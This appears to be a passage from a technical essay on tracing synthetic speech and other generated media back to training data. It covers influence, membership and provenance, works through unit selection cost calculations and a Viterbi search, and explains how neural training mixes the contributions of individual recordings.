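# Tracing generated speech and media back to training data: from unit selection to neural synthesis

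## What tracing an output to its source can mean

A speech synthesizer is a program that turns text into speech. Most synthesizers depend on recordings of people talking, which they use in one of two ways. The older method, unit selection, stores the recordings as short labelled stretches called units and joins selected units to make a new sentence. The system can therefore list the recording behind every piece of the sentence. Neural synthesis uses the recordings to adjust the numbers inside a neural network, which then generates new sound. It can't provide the same list because it doesn't build the sentence out of recorded pieces.

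An output's provenance is the account of where it came from, in whole or in part. Actors, courts, privacy auditors and researchers who study why models misbehave want to know the provenance of generated speech, text, images and music. They do not all want the same information, so a method that answers one group's question can be useless to another.

### A synthesizer with a single parameter

The training set is the examples from which a model learns. For a synthesizer, these are mostly recordings with their transcripts. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and large models have billions of them. The loss measures how far the model's output is from an example. The gradient gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises or falls as that parameter increases slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction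 that lowers the loss.

A toy case shows the whole procedure. Suppose a synthesizer has to learn only how long to hold the vowel "ah", and keeps the answer in one parameter, w, in milliseconds. Three people record the vowel. Ana's lasts 100 milliseconds, Ben's 120 and Carla's 140. Let the loss be the squared error, added up over the recordings:

L(w) = (w − 100)² + (w − 120)² + (w − 140)²

The gradient is then 6(w − 120). If w starts at 150, the gradient is 180, and a step of one tenth of the gradient lowers w to 132. The next two steps lower it to 124.8 and 121.92, and training settles at 120, the average of the three.

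A synthesizer trained on three recordings of "ah", lasting 100, 120 and 140 milliseconds, always produces their average, 120. Ben's recording matches that exactly, so Ben looks like the source. But retraining without his recording leaves the output unchanged, because the average of 100 and 140 is also 120. Retraining without Carla's 140-millisecond recording instead lowers the output to 110, even though hers is longer than anything the synthesizer produces. A fourth person, Dev, whom nobody recorded, may also happen to say "ah" in 120 milliseconds.

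Ben's recording can still affect the output, because the effect of deleting one example depends on which others remain. If Carla's recording is already gone, deleting Ben's lowers the output from 110 to 100.

### Four questions

"Where did this come from?" can mean at least four things:

1. Whose recorded sound is in this output? A source recording is one whose actual sound is present in it. The toy synthesizer has none, since all it stores is a number.
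2. Which training examples changed the output? The influence of an example is how much the output would differ if that example had been absent. Carla's recording has an influence of 10 milliseconds and Ben's has none.
3. Was this example in the training set? This is membership, and the answer is yes or no: yes for Ana, Ben and Carla, no for Dev.
4. Which model produced the output? A rival synthesizer that learned from entirely different people could also produce a vowel of 120 milliseconds.

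The last question is the furthest from the other three. *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (2026) is about telling apart the output of dozens of English synthesizers, which doesn't require knowing whose recordings any of them learned from. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DualMark* that most audio watermarks also identify the model but not its training data.

Influence is much harder to measure in a real network than in the toy example. Training usually involves chance, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different models. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, a study of music generators, that the measured effect of removing one example can be noisy and vary from run to run. Retraining a large model once for every example would also take far too much computation. Researchers therefore estimate influence,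 and methods that score training examples in this way are called training-data attribution.

Dev's situation resembles a well-known case from May 2024, when the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, sounded like her. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), Sky was the natural speaking voice of a different actress, whom the company had cast before it approached Johansson. The Washington Post listened to that actress's first voice test and found it identical to Sky, as reported in The Spokesman-Review's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*. This is good evidence about whom OpenAI cast, but answering the membership question would require a list of everything the speech model learned from.

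Some synthetic voices do not belong to any real person. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018) describes fictitious speakers whose voices measured as distinct from those of the training speakers. TacoSpawn, the system in *Speaker Generation* (2021), learns how the voices in its training set are distributed and draws new ones from that distribution. In *Eigenvoice Synthesis based on Model Editing for Speaker Generation*, Murata, Miyazaki and colleagues (2025) generate new voices by sampling new values for the model's parameters. It still makes sense to ask which recordings influenced such a voice, but not whose voice it is.

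Influence without likeness, as in Carla's situation, also occurs in music. Reviewing earlier experiments, Han and colleagues report that a training track's similarity to a generated piece is on average a poor guide to its influence, and that some similar tracks have a negative effect. The two measures did agree on the most influential tracks. Searching for similar tracks may therefore find the largest contributors but give a poor estimate of most other tracks' influence.

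A complete record of the training set does not reveal influence either. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, audited a collection of synthetic Japanese speech about handing over patients between carers. For two training runs, they could name all 182 examples that went in and match the stored outputs to the 39 test items, but they still had no influence score for any single example. Each training clip was also itself the output of other models. They recommend storing "generated-from" and "trained-on" as different kinds of link, because what produced a clip is separate from what the clip went on to cause.

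### Support and cause

With text, people most often confuse a document that supports an answer with a document that caused the model to give it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the first kind corroborative and the second contributive. Suppose a model answers that the moon is 3,475 kilometers across. Any astronomy page with that figure corroborates the answer, whether or not the model trained on it. A contributive document has to be in the training set, and the counterfactual test for one is to train the model without it and see how its output changes.

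Even then, one has to decide what counts as a change. If the retrained model outputs "at least 3,000 kilometers", the content of the answer has changed, so the document contributed to the original content. If it outputs "3,475,000 meters", the content is the same, although the loss on the original wording may have changed a lot. Worledge and colleagues would prefer to measure the content, but the methods they surveyed measure the loss because it is smooth and easier to work with.

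In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much support and cause differ in practice. For each of about 5,400 facts, they searched all 365 million passages in the training set of an 8-billion-parameter language model. They retrieved ten passages with BM25, a classical search method that matches words, and ten with TrackStar, their own method, which compares gradients. BM25 found at least one passage that stated the fact in 84.5% of cases, and TrackStar did so in 51.5%. They then gave the model one more training step on each retrieved passage and measured the rise in the probability of the correct answer. TrackStar's passages raised it by 2.11% on average, but BM25's raised it by only 0.83%.

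So the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most influence the model to produce it. The size of this gap should be treated with some caution, because taking one extra step at the end of training is not the same as leaving a passage out from the beginning, and the test favors gradient-based methods. Some of the retrieved passages were also irrelevant. For the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, TrackStar's top result was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra, which mentions neither Munich nor Germany. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learns such a common fact early in training, after which the passages that state it produce little gradient. They also found that as models grew and trained for longer, the most influential passages were more likely to support the fact.

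One way around the problem is to use invented facts. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that do not exist, then trained other models further on those articles. A model that later answers a question about one of these inventions presumably learned the answer from the article, so the article that supports the answer is also its cause. The benchmark also contains decoys that stay on the topic but leave out the crucial fact. The best conventional search put the true source among its first ten results 35.0% of the time, and a ranking model trained for the purpose did so 52.2% of the time. Both were tested under much easier conditions than an ordinary training set would present.

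For sound, the closest equivalent of a supporting document is a recording that resembles the output, and it is equally weak evidence of what caused the output. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates the claim that a certain track went into a piece of generated music from the claim that the track shaped it. Resemblance does not establish the first claim, since other tracks may share the same rhythm or playing style, and proving the first does not establish the second.

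### Who needs which answer

Performers who want credit or pay need different evidence depending on what the payment is for. A flat fee for use in training requires only proof of membership in the training data, while a royalty on each output requires evidence of influence on that output. Worledge and colleagues argue that a payment scheme must find nearly all the contributors and give the same result when someone repeats the calculation. Han and colleagues note that in many studies a few training examples rank as most influential for almost every output. A royalty based on the raw scores would therefore pay the same few people for almost every output.

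Courts may consider whom listeners associate with a voice instead of whose recordings produced it. In August 2025 the Berlin Regional Court ruled on two YouTube videos with an AI voice that resembled Manfred Lehmann, the German voice of Bruce Willis. *The individual voice in the crosshairs of Artificial Intelligence*, by Dittl and Arndt, recounts the channel owner's argument that the voice was merely an imitation. That would have been a strong defence if the case had depended on whose recordings were used, but the court held the method of production irrelevant, according to The IPKat's *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims ‘Yippee-ki-yay’ to AI-voice cloning* (2025). Even a perfect record of the training set would therefore not have affected this kind of claim. The court considered whether a significant part of the audience would assume that Lehmann had consented, and it treated viewers'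 comments naming him as evidence. He received €2,000 per video.

In the German case GEMA v. Suno, which Kim and colleagues discuss, a court of first instance held that a music generator infringed copyright in works that it had memorized and reproduced. That judgment, which was not yet final in October 2026, concerns copying from the training set. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that book narrators and others are suing the two companies, alleging that their voices were used to develop AI systems, which raises the question of membership. A single dispute can also involve both likeness and membership. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the former radio host David Greene thought he heard his own voice in a Google product, and that the company said it had hired an actor.

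Privacy auditors care about membership even when a recording had no effect on the model. If a training set consists of calls to a clinic, the presence of someone's voice reveals that the person was a patient. An auditor who tested for influence instead would wrongly clear a case like Ben's. But membership is not always a simple yes or no. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) points out that a record can be absent from a training set while near-copies of it are present, so "absent" covers two quite different situations. Influence does matter for requests to delete personal data, because the person making the request wants the recording to stop affecting what the model does.

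Researchers who trace unwanted behavior look for its causes in the training set so that they can remove them. They also need the documents they find to support what the output says. Worledge and colleagues warn that influence methods can flag documents unrelated in meaning to the output, and that removing these may not change what the output means. Chang and colleagues tried this kind of debugging on 1,592 questions that their model had answered wrongly. For 28.5% of the wrong answers, they found influential passages that supported the answer, and many of these answers turned out to be correct alternatives. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key had "comedian". More often, the influential passages matched only part of the question or answer, such as a name. This suggests that the model had been guessing from fragments, in which case there may be no single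 bad document to delete.

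## How unit selection builds speech from recordings

A unit selection synthesizer must select its recordings before it can produce sound, so keeping a list of them takes almost no extra work.

Earlier systems that joined recorded pieces usually kept a single example of each piece, typically a diphone, which runs from the middle of one speech sound to the middle of the next. That example seldom had the right pitch and length for a new sentence, so the synthesizer had to alter it, which made the voice less natural. *Optimising selection of units from speech databases for concatenative synthesis* (Black and Campbell, 1995) presented a general method for choosing among many examples of each sound, taken from natural speech. *Unit Selection in a Concatenative Speech Synthesis System* (Hunt and Black, 1996) gave the method the form that later systems built on.

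Their synthesizer, CHATR, came from the ATR laboratories in Kyoto. Each of its databases held between 10 and 150 minutes of one person's speech. An hour of speech contained about 40,000 units, each one phoneme long. A phoneme is one of the distinct sounds of a language, such as the "s" in "sun".

### From text to a target

To synthesize the word "sun", CHATR first converts it into three phonemes (s, uh and n), then predicts a pitch, duration and power (roughly, loudness) for each. The result, called the target, describes the speech to be made but contains no audio.

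The recordings need a description of each unit. A person, or a speech recognizer using the transcript, marks where each phoneme begins and ends, and software then measures every unit's pitch, duration and power. The description also includes the phonemes on either side, because the mouth moves gradually from one sound to the next, so an "uh" after "s" differs slightly from an "uh" after "t".

All of this goes into an index. The *UniSyn synthesizer* chapter of the manual for Festival, a synthesizer from the University of Edinburgh's Centre for Speech Technology Research (CSTR), gives sample entries. One places the diphone "r-uh" in recording edx_1001, starting at 0.225 seconds and ending at 0.320, with the change from "r" to "uh" at 0.261. That index covers a database with one example per diphone, but unit selection needs the same details for every example. Campbell (1996) explained in *High-definition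 speech synthesis* that CHATR's selection step produces a list of places in the original recordings rather than speech sounds.

### The two costs

The target cost measures how badly a candidate unit fits the target. For a target phoneme tᵢ and a candidate uᵢ, it is a weighted sum of differences:

T(tᵢ, uᵢ) = w₁D₁(tᵢ, uᵢ) + w₂D₂(tᵢ, uᵢ) + … + wₚDₚ(tᵢ, uᵢ)

Each D is one difference, and each w sets how much that difference matters. Hunt and Black used 20 to 30 differences. Some are plain numbers, such as the gap in pitch. Others compare the neighbouring phonemes on features such as voicing or where in the mouth the speaker forms the sound, scoring 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The candidate must be the same phoneme as the target.

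The concatenation cost, or join cost, estimates how well two units will sound one after the other:

J(uᵢ₋₁, uᵢ) = v₁E₁(uᵢ₋₁, uᵢ) + v₂E₂(uᵢ₋₁, uᵢ) + v₃E₃(uᵢ₋₁, uᵢ)

Here E₁ is the cepstral distance, which measures how much the balance of frequencies changes at the join. E₂ and E₃ are the jumps in power (on a logarithmic scale) and in pitch, and the v's are again weights. The total cost of a sequence of n units is

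C = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ T(tᵢ, uᵢ) + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ J(uᵢ₋₁, uᵢ) + J(silence, u₁) + J(uₙ, silence)

The last two terms cover the transitions from silence at the start and back to silence at the end. The synthesizer then searches for the sequence with the lowest C.

### Building "sun" from other words

Suppose the speaker never recorded "sun", and the database has two candidates for each of its phonemes. The costs in this example are invented.

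| Phoneme | Taken from | File | Start (s) | End (s) | Target cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | "sudden" | 07 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 3 |
| s | "safe" | 12 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 1 |
| uh | "sudden" | 07 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 2 |
| uh | "tunnel" | 31 | 2.05 | 2.13 | 3 |
| n | "run" | 19 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1 |
| n | "tunnel" | 31 | 2.13 | 2.20 | 4 |

The target cost of each of the two vowels is the weighted sum of its differences from the target. Suppose the target "uh" has a pitch of 120 hertz and a duration of 90 milliseconds, and the weights are 0.1 per hertz, 0.1 per millisecond and 1 for a mismatch in the surrounding sounds. The "uh" in "sudden" has the right duration, but its pitch is 130 hertz, which adds 1, and a "d" follows it instead of an "n", which adds another 1. Its target cost is 2. The "uh" in "tunnel" is 10 hertz too low and 10 milliseconds too short, and it follows a "t" instead of an "s". Each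 difference adds 1, so its target cost is 3.

The joins cost as follows:

| Left unit | Right unit | Join cost |
|---|---|---|
| s in "sudden" | uh in "sudden" | 0 |
| s in "sudden" | uh in "tunnel" | 4 |
| s in "safe" | uh in "sudden" | 5 |
| s in "safe" | uh in "tunnel" | 4 |
| uh in "sudden" | n in "run" | 2 |
| uh in "sudden" | n in "tunnel" | 4 |
| uh in "tunnel" | n in "run" | 5 |
| uh in "tunnel" | n in "tunnel" | 0 |

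Leaving out the silence terms, there are eight possible paths. A Viterbi search avoids adding up every one of them. It works from left to right and keeps only the cheapest way of reaching each candidate:

- uh in "sudden": 3 + 0 + 2 = 5 from "sudden", or 1 + 5 + 2 = 8 from "safe". Keep 5.
- uh in "tunnel": 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 from "sudden", or 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 from "safe". Keep 8.
- n in "run": 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 from "sudden", or 8 + 5 + 1 = 14 from "tunnel". Keep 8.
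- n in "tunnel": 5 + 4 + 4 = 13 from "sudden", or 8 + 0 + 4 = 12 from "tunnel". Keep 12.

The lowest total is 8, so the synthesizer joins the "su" of "sudden" to the "n" of "run". It copies file 07 from 0.41 to 0.62 seconds and file 19 from 0.88 to 0.96 seconds. Those two copying instructions are the provenance record. They also show that 0.21 of the 0.29 seconds of sound came from file 07 and 0.08 from file 19.

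Real databases offer far more choice. Strom and King (2008), in *Investigating festival's target cost function using perceptual experiments*, counted 147,820 ways to fill just two neighbouring diphones in the sentence "My name is Roger". Hunt and Black therefore pruned the search. They first selected units whose neighbouring phonemes resembled the target's, then narrowed these by target cost and finally by join cost, leaving only 10 to 20 at each step. This let CHATR search about 100,000 units in close to real time on a workstation of that era. A pruned search can miss the lowest-cost path, but Hunt and Black found that this had little effect on quality. It doesn't make the record less accurate, because the record lists the units that the synthesizer actually used.

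*Natural-Sounding Speech Synthesis Using Variable-Length Units* (Yi and Glass, 1998) gives a real example of such a path. Their synthesizer at MIT had to say city names using recordings of common English words. It made "Acapulco" from the first vowel of "acclamations", the "co" of "teleconnect", the "p" of "poorhouse", the "ul" of "fulcrum" and the "koe" of "pekoe".

CHATR kept similar records. *CHATR the Corpus; a 20-year-old archive of Concatenative Speech Synthesis* (Campbell, 2016) lists commands that return the selected units and compare them with their targets. The archive also preserves a page, made for the New York Times, that pictures each waveform segment in the sentence "it sounds just like me" and gives details of the context it came from. Festival stores the chosen units in the same data structure as the sentence's words and syllables, according to CSTR's *The Festival Speech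 Synthesis System*.

A source recording doesn't have to contain anything like the new sentence. The CHATR developers bought a cassette book read by Tetsuko Kuroyanagi, a Japanese television personality, and made a database from it with permission. Her synthetic voice then spoke English and Korean as well as Japanese. The record for a Korean sentence she never spoke would still point to moments in her reading of the book.

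### Why neighbouring units join for free

The joins inside "sudden" and "tunnel" are inaudible because the speaker moved from one sound to the next without a break in the original recording. Hunt and Black therefore set the join cost to zero whenever two units were consecutive in the database.

This rule can outweigh a better match. The "s" in "safe" fits the target better than the "s" in "sudden", with a target cost of 1 against 3, but the "s" in "sudden" is chosen because its join cost to the vowel is 0. If that join had cost 4, the winning path would have totalled 12, more than the 11 for a path that took its "s" from "safe" and the rest from "sudden" and "run".

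These lower join costs add up over a sentence, so the search tends to take syllables, words or longer phrases from one recording where it can. *Very Fast Unit Selection Using Viterbi Search with Zero-Concatenation-Cost Chains* (2014) exploits this by treating runs of neighbouring units as ready-made chains, so that the search doesn't need to compute the join costs inside them. Long runs also shorten the provenance record. If the text matches something the speaker recorded, the whole output may be a replay of one recording.

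The preference for unbroken runs can go wrong. *Multisyn* (Clark, Richmond and King, 2007), which describes a later unit selection engine for Festival, reports that speech usually sounded very unnatural if the last unit of a phrase did not come from the end of a recorded phrase. A large penalty on such units did not reliably prevent them. When one came at the end of a long unbroken run, the earlier joins carried no penalty and could make up for it, so the reason for choosing the last unit lay several units back.

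### Deleting a recording

With unit selection, one can measure what a recording contributed by removing it and searching again. *SDB* (Sann, 1998) documents ATR software that can do this, a new unit database for CHATR. One command excludes a whole recording from the search, and another excludes a single unit. A third excludes a recorded sentence and then rebuilds it from the remaining units. The software can also write out the selected path with the target and join costs at each step.

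If "sudden" is removed from the example, only one "s" and one "uh" remain. The path with the lowest total cost, now 12, joins the "s" of "safe" to the "un" of "tunnel". The "n" of "run" is still in the database and still the best match for the target, but it is no longer used because it joins badly to the vowel of "tunnel".

Removing "run" instead of "sudden" gives the same result, even though "run" supplied only the last 0.08 seconds. The only "n" left is the one in "tunnel", and the lowest-cost path to it goes through the vowel of "tunnel", at 12, rather than the vowel of "sudden", at 13. Removing a recording that supplied just over a quarter of the sound therefore changes all of it. A royalty based on duration would give file 07 nearly three quarters of the money, while one based on the effect of removal would treat the two files equally.

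Removing "safe" alone changes nothing, since the original path never used it. But if "sudden" has already been removed, "safe" holds the only "s" left in the database, and without it the synthesizer can't produce the word. Ben's recording of "ah" was a similar case.

These results are exact as long as everything outside the search stays the same. The search involves no randomness, so a second run gives the same path. Excluding a file requires no retraining.

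### What happens to the sound after selection

The record shows where each piece of sound came from, but the synthesizer may have altered the piece afterwards. PSOLA, a common technique, changes the pitch and duration of a recording by rearranging short, overlapping slices. Hunt and Black included pitch and duration in the target cost largely to reduce the need for such changes, since heavy ones lower the quality. According to Campbell's account of the archive, CHATR was the first system to join raw stretches of waveform without any signal processing.

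Others at ATR and Edinburgh thought this was too strict. Sann concluded that CHATR would almost certainly have to give up plain splicing, because many otherwise suitable units could not be joined without an audible break. Aalto University's *Concatenative speech synthesis* recommends smoothing pitch, energy and frequency balance at the joins while avoiding aggressive changes to the units.

Smoothing complicates the record slightly. Multisyn, for example, rebuilds the waveform from windows that each span two cycles of the voice's vibration. Where windows from two recordings overlap at a join, the output briefly mixes both. A complete record would have to include such operations as well as the file names and times. The program can log every operation because it carries them all out itself.

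Black (1996) reports in *Building practical speech synthesis systems* that a single labelling error can spoil a phrase. CHATR's largest English database had almost 100,000 units but sounded much worse than one with 40,000, apparently because the smaller one was labelled more carefully. If an "n" is labelled "m", the record still gives the right file and time, but the wrong reason for using that piece.

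### A record of sound and a record of choice

The University of Edinburgh's *Unit Selection* describes three synthetic voices that are built from the same recordings and differ only in how the program calculates the join cost. Any difference in their speech therefore comes from which pieces of the recordings the program chooses. A list of source recordings does not explain that choice. An explanation would also need the weights, the predicted target and the labels, all of which depended on speech data in CHATR.

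Hunt and Black tried two ways of learning the weights, both of which compare synthetic speech, or individual units, with real speech. In the first, they held back a recorded sentence and used its measured pitch, duration and power as the target. They then synthesized the sentence from the remaining recordings with many different weight settings, and looked for the setting whose output was closest to the originals across at least ten sentences. This took more than 150 hours for an hour of recordings.

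The second way to set the weights was up to a hundred times faster. It treats each unit in the database as a target and finds the 20 units of the same phoneme that sound most like it. Linear regression then finds the weights that best predict the difference in sound from differences in features such as pitch, duration and context. Every unit takes part in this calculation, so a recording can influence which other recordings the synthesizer uses even if none of its own sound appears in any output.

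It is hard to say how strong this influence was. Hunt and Black found that learned weights of either kind gave consistently better speech than weights set by hand. Sann was more sceptical. He said that the learned distance functions mostly reflected pitch, and that the other features correlated very poorly with the real differences in sound. If he was right, many of the learned weights had little basis in the recordings.

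The predicted pitch is a clearer case. Black describes a model, trained on real speech, that predicts three pitch values for every syllable. One training database, a set of recordings of a newsreader, contained only three phrases that ended with a rise in pitch. The model trained on it did not produce such rises even where the labels called for them. The search would then look for units with a level or falling pitch. The path would list those units accurately, but it would not show that the newsreader's habits were the reason they were chosen.

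The deletion experiment therefore has two versions. The quick version excludes a recording and reruns the search with the old weights and pitch model, which gives the exact effect of making the recording's sound unavailable. The full version also relearns everything that the recording helped to shape. Black put the time for retraining the weights at about an hour, even for a large database. Retraining them once for each of 500 recordings would have taken about three weeks on one machine, not counting the pitch and duration models.

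Some later systems depended less on learned components. In Multisyn, Clark and colleagues set the weights of the target cost by hand, with 15 for matching the position in the phrase, 10 for matching the stress, and as low as 3 for matching the following phoneme. They looked for units from a similar linguistic context and accepted the pitch and duration of those units instead of predicting them. These two choices remove two of the ways an unused recording could affect the output.

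It does not remove them all. Multisyn finds phoneme boundaries with a speech recognizer trained on the whole database, and it scales the parts of the join cost by averages and variances over that same database. Removing a recording and rebuilding the voice might therefore move a boundary in another recording by a few milliseconds, or change which of two units with nearly equal costs is selected.

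### Choosing from clusters

A year after Hunt and Black's paper, *Automatically Clustering Similar Units for Unit Selection in Speech Synthesis* (1997) replaced the weighted target cost with groups of similar units. Black and Taylor's program measures how different the examples of a phoneme sound from one another. It then splits them into groups with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the unit is in a stressed syllable or at the end of a phrase. At each split, it picks the question that produces groups whose units sound most alike. It stops before the groups become too small, with a typical minimum of 10 to 20 units.

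To synthesize a phoneme, the program answers the questions for the target and follows the tree to one cluster. The members of that cluster are the candidates, and the search minimizes

C = Σᵢ [D(uᵢ) + W · J(uᵢ₋₁, uᵢ)]

where D(uᵢ) is the distance of a unit from the centre of its cluster, J is the join cost and W is the weight given to joins. Synthesis is faster, because the program has already calculated the equivalent of the target cost.

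The output still consists of recorded units, and the path still lists them. But Black and Taylor let the program move the join to a smoother place, sometimes more than halfway into the preceding phoneme, so an accurate record must give the actual cutting points, not just the labelled boundaries.

Clustering makes the choice harder to trace, because the centre depends on every member. Suppose a cluster holds four units that differ only in pitch, at 100, 110, 130 and 160 hertz, and that all joins are equally good. The average is 125, so the unit at 130 is chosen because it is closest. If someone deletes the recording with the unit at 160, the average falls to about 113 and the unit at 110 is chosen instead. Removing a unit that was never in the output has changed which recording is used. To see this effect, one has to recalculate the centre, and in a real system perhaps the tree as well. If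 one excludes the unit but keeps the old centre, the unit at 130 is still chosen.

Listeners would not notice many such changes. Black and Taylor made the database smaller by removing the units furthest from the centre of each cluster. Removing 20% of all units made no significant difference to quality, and they could remove up to half without seriously harming it. In one test, removing one or two units from every cluster made no audible difference, even though two of the selected units changed. The same sentence can evidently be built from different recordings and sound just as good, so listening is a poor substitute for checking which units were selected.

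### When a statistical model chooses the recordings

Hybrid systems use a trained model of speech to decide which recordings fit. Sann was already experimenting with this in 1998, using hidden Markov models, which represent each phoneme as a short series of states and give the probabilities of different sounds for each state. To judge how well an "uh" recorded before "d" would fit where an "uh" before "n" is needed, Sann's program compares the model's final states for the two contexts. The more their probability distributions differ, the higher the target cost. He noted that the method needed further testing.

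In later hybrids, the model often scores each candidate directly by computing how probable its sound is in the required context. Less probable sounds get a higher target cost. As before, a Viterbi search then finds the path with the lowest combined target and join costs. Because the output still consists entirely of recorded units, the path remains a complete record of whose sound it contains.

The reason for choosing a particular unit is harder to trace, because the model's parameters, like the single number in the "ah" synthesizer, combine information from all the training recordings. The system may choose a candidate because hundreds of other recordings together led the model to rate its sound as probable, but the parameters don't store each recording's contribution separately. Finding one recording's effect on the choice would require retraining the model without it.

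Some hybrids also use the model to generate sound where the database has no good unit. When a sentence mixes recorded and generated sound, the path can still give a file and a time for every recorded piece, but the generated pieces have no source file or time.

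## How neural synthesis turns recordings into shared parameters

Statistical parametric synthesis, the main rival of unit selection in the 2000s, generates all of its sound and does not need the recordings after training. *Statistical Parametric Speech Synthesis*, by Zen, Tokuda and Black, describes it as generating the average of sets of similar-sounding speech segments.

To build a voice, a program measures the pitch, balance of frequencies and noisiness of the recordings every few milliseconds. Decision trees sort these measurements into groups by context, much as Black and Taylor's program sorted units into clusters, and the synthesizer stores each group's average and spread. To produce a new sentence, it looks up the groups that fit the text, puts their averages in order and smooths the jumps between them. A vocoder then turns the result into speech.

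The four units in the earlier example have pitches of 100, 110, 130 and 160 hertz. Unit selection played the one at 130. A parametric synthesizer would use the average, 125, which is not the pitch of any of the four recordings. The output therefore has no single source recording, but a developer who kept the list of group members could still calculate how much each recording contributed to the pitch. The average is the sum of a quarter of each pitch, so the recordings contribute 25, 27.5, 32.5 and 40 hertz. The developer could print these four numbers beside the output. They would add up to the output pitch but leave out some of the recordings' effects, such as their influence on where the decision tree split.

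A finished voice contains only the statistics. Zen and colleagues report that one team's voices from 2005 each took up less than 2 megabytes. An hour of speech, stored as 16,000 two-byte numbers per second, takes up about 115 megabytes.

Some systems also averaged across people, training an "average voice" on several speakers and then shifting its parameters towards a new person using a few minutes of that person's speech. According to Zen and colleagues, this worked as well as or better than a model trained only on the new person's speech, even when hours of it were available. Recordings of other people could therefore improve a synthetic voice that did not sound like them.

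However, averaging made the speech worse. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, gives the example of "I like apples", where a speaker might stress any one of the three words. Nobody would say the average of those three versions. Averaging also flattens the intonation and makes the sound muffled or buzzy. Even the best parametric systems sounded less natural than good unit selection (*Attributing Modelling Errors in HMM Synthesis*). The alternative is to model the whole range of possible versions and draw one at random.

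### One sample at a time

Digital audio is a series of numbers called samples. Van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, trained a neural network at Google DeepMind to predict each sample from the ones before it. They wrote the probability of a whole recording as a product:

p(x₁, …, x_T | h) = p(x₁ | h) · p(x₂ | x₁, h) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}, h)

Each x is a sample, and h stands for the other inputs, such as the phonemes to be spoken and their pitch. In practice, WaveNet's speech synthesizer used the previous 240 milliseconds of audio, or 3,840 samples, when predicting each new sample.

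A 16-bit sample can have 65,536 different values. To avoid calculating that many probabilities at every step, WaveNet first rescales each sample, a number between −1 and 1, with the formula

f(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + 255|x|) / ln(256)

and then rounds the result to one of 256 values. The logarithm gives quiet sounds finer steps. Samples below 1% of the maximum take up about 23% of the new scale.

To generate speech, the network calculates a probability for each of the 256 values. The program draws one value at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the series and repeats. WaveNet would need 4,640 random draws to make the 0.29 seconds of "sun" that the unit selection synthesizer made with two copying instructions. A program could log every draw with its probabilities, but the log wouldn't include any recording's name, because the program doesn't read any recordings as it generates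 speech.

A much cruder predictor would make it possible to trace each probability to specific recordings. It would keep a table of every run of samples in the recordings, counting which sample came next and in which file. Each probability would be a sum of counts from identifiable files. But two recordings will practically never contain the same 3,840 samples in a row, so the table would be useless for a new sentence. WaveNet can handle runs that aren't in the recordings because it uses parameters instead of a table, and training on each recording adjusts the same parameters.

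### How training mixes the recordings

Training usually adjusts the parameters after each example or small batch of examples, without waiting to go through the whole training set. Let θ₀ be the parameters at the start, zₜ the example used at step t, and η the step size. Each step is

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(zₜ, θₜ₋₁)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. After T steps, the parameters are

θ_T = θ₀ − η[∇L(z₁, θ₀) + ∇L(z₂, θ₁) + … + ∇L(z_T, θ_{T−1})]

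Someone who saved every training update could add up the ones that came from a particular recording, but the sum would not isolate that recording's contribution, because each gradient also depends on all the examples before it. For instance, the gradient for the second example depends on θ₁, the parameters after the first example has changed them.

Suppose the "ah" synthesizer's single parameter starts at 150 ms and is trained once on each recording, in the order Ana (100 ms), Ben (120 ms), Carla (140 ms). With a step size of 0.25, each update moves the parameter halfway to the current recording's duration. It goes from 150 ms to 125 ms, then to 122.5 ms, and ends at 131.25 ms.

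| Recording | Saved update (ms) | Output if this recording is left out (ms) | Effect of the recording on the output (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −25 | 137.5 | −6.25 |
| Ben | −2.5 | 132.5 | −1.25 |
| Carla | +8.75 | 122.5 | +8.75 |

Ana's saved update is four times as large as her effect on the output. Without her recording, Ben's update would have been −15 instead of −2.5, and Carla's would have been +2.5 instead of +8.75, so the later updates would have made up for most of her absence. The saved updates add up to the total change of −18.75, but they don't measure the effect of removing a recording. The effects of removal add up to only +1.25.

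The updates also depend on the order of the recordings. If training goes through them in reverse, the output is 116.25 and Ben's update is −12.5, five times as large as before.

In this example the output is the parameter itself. A real network multiplies parameters together over many layers, so the effect of one person's recordings can depend on another's. Suppose an output is a × b and both numbers start at 1. Ana's recordings raise a to 3 and Ben's raise b to 4, so the output rises from 1 to 12. Ana's change alone would have raised it by 2, and Ben's alone by 3. The remaining 6 requires both changes. One could split it evenly or in proportion to the other two amounts, but someone has to choose the rule because the network contains no record of how much is due to each person.

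Each recording still has a definite influence on the output if the training procedure is fixed. But unlike the stretches of sound copied in unit selection, these influences do not add up to the whole output.

Real training mixes the examples even more thoroughly. *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) describes the training of Tacotron 2, a Google synthesizer made of two networks. The first turns text into a mel spectrogram, a table that gives the strength of 80 frequency bands every 12.5 milliseconds. The second, a modified WaveNet, turns the spectrogram into sound.

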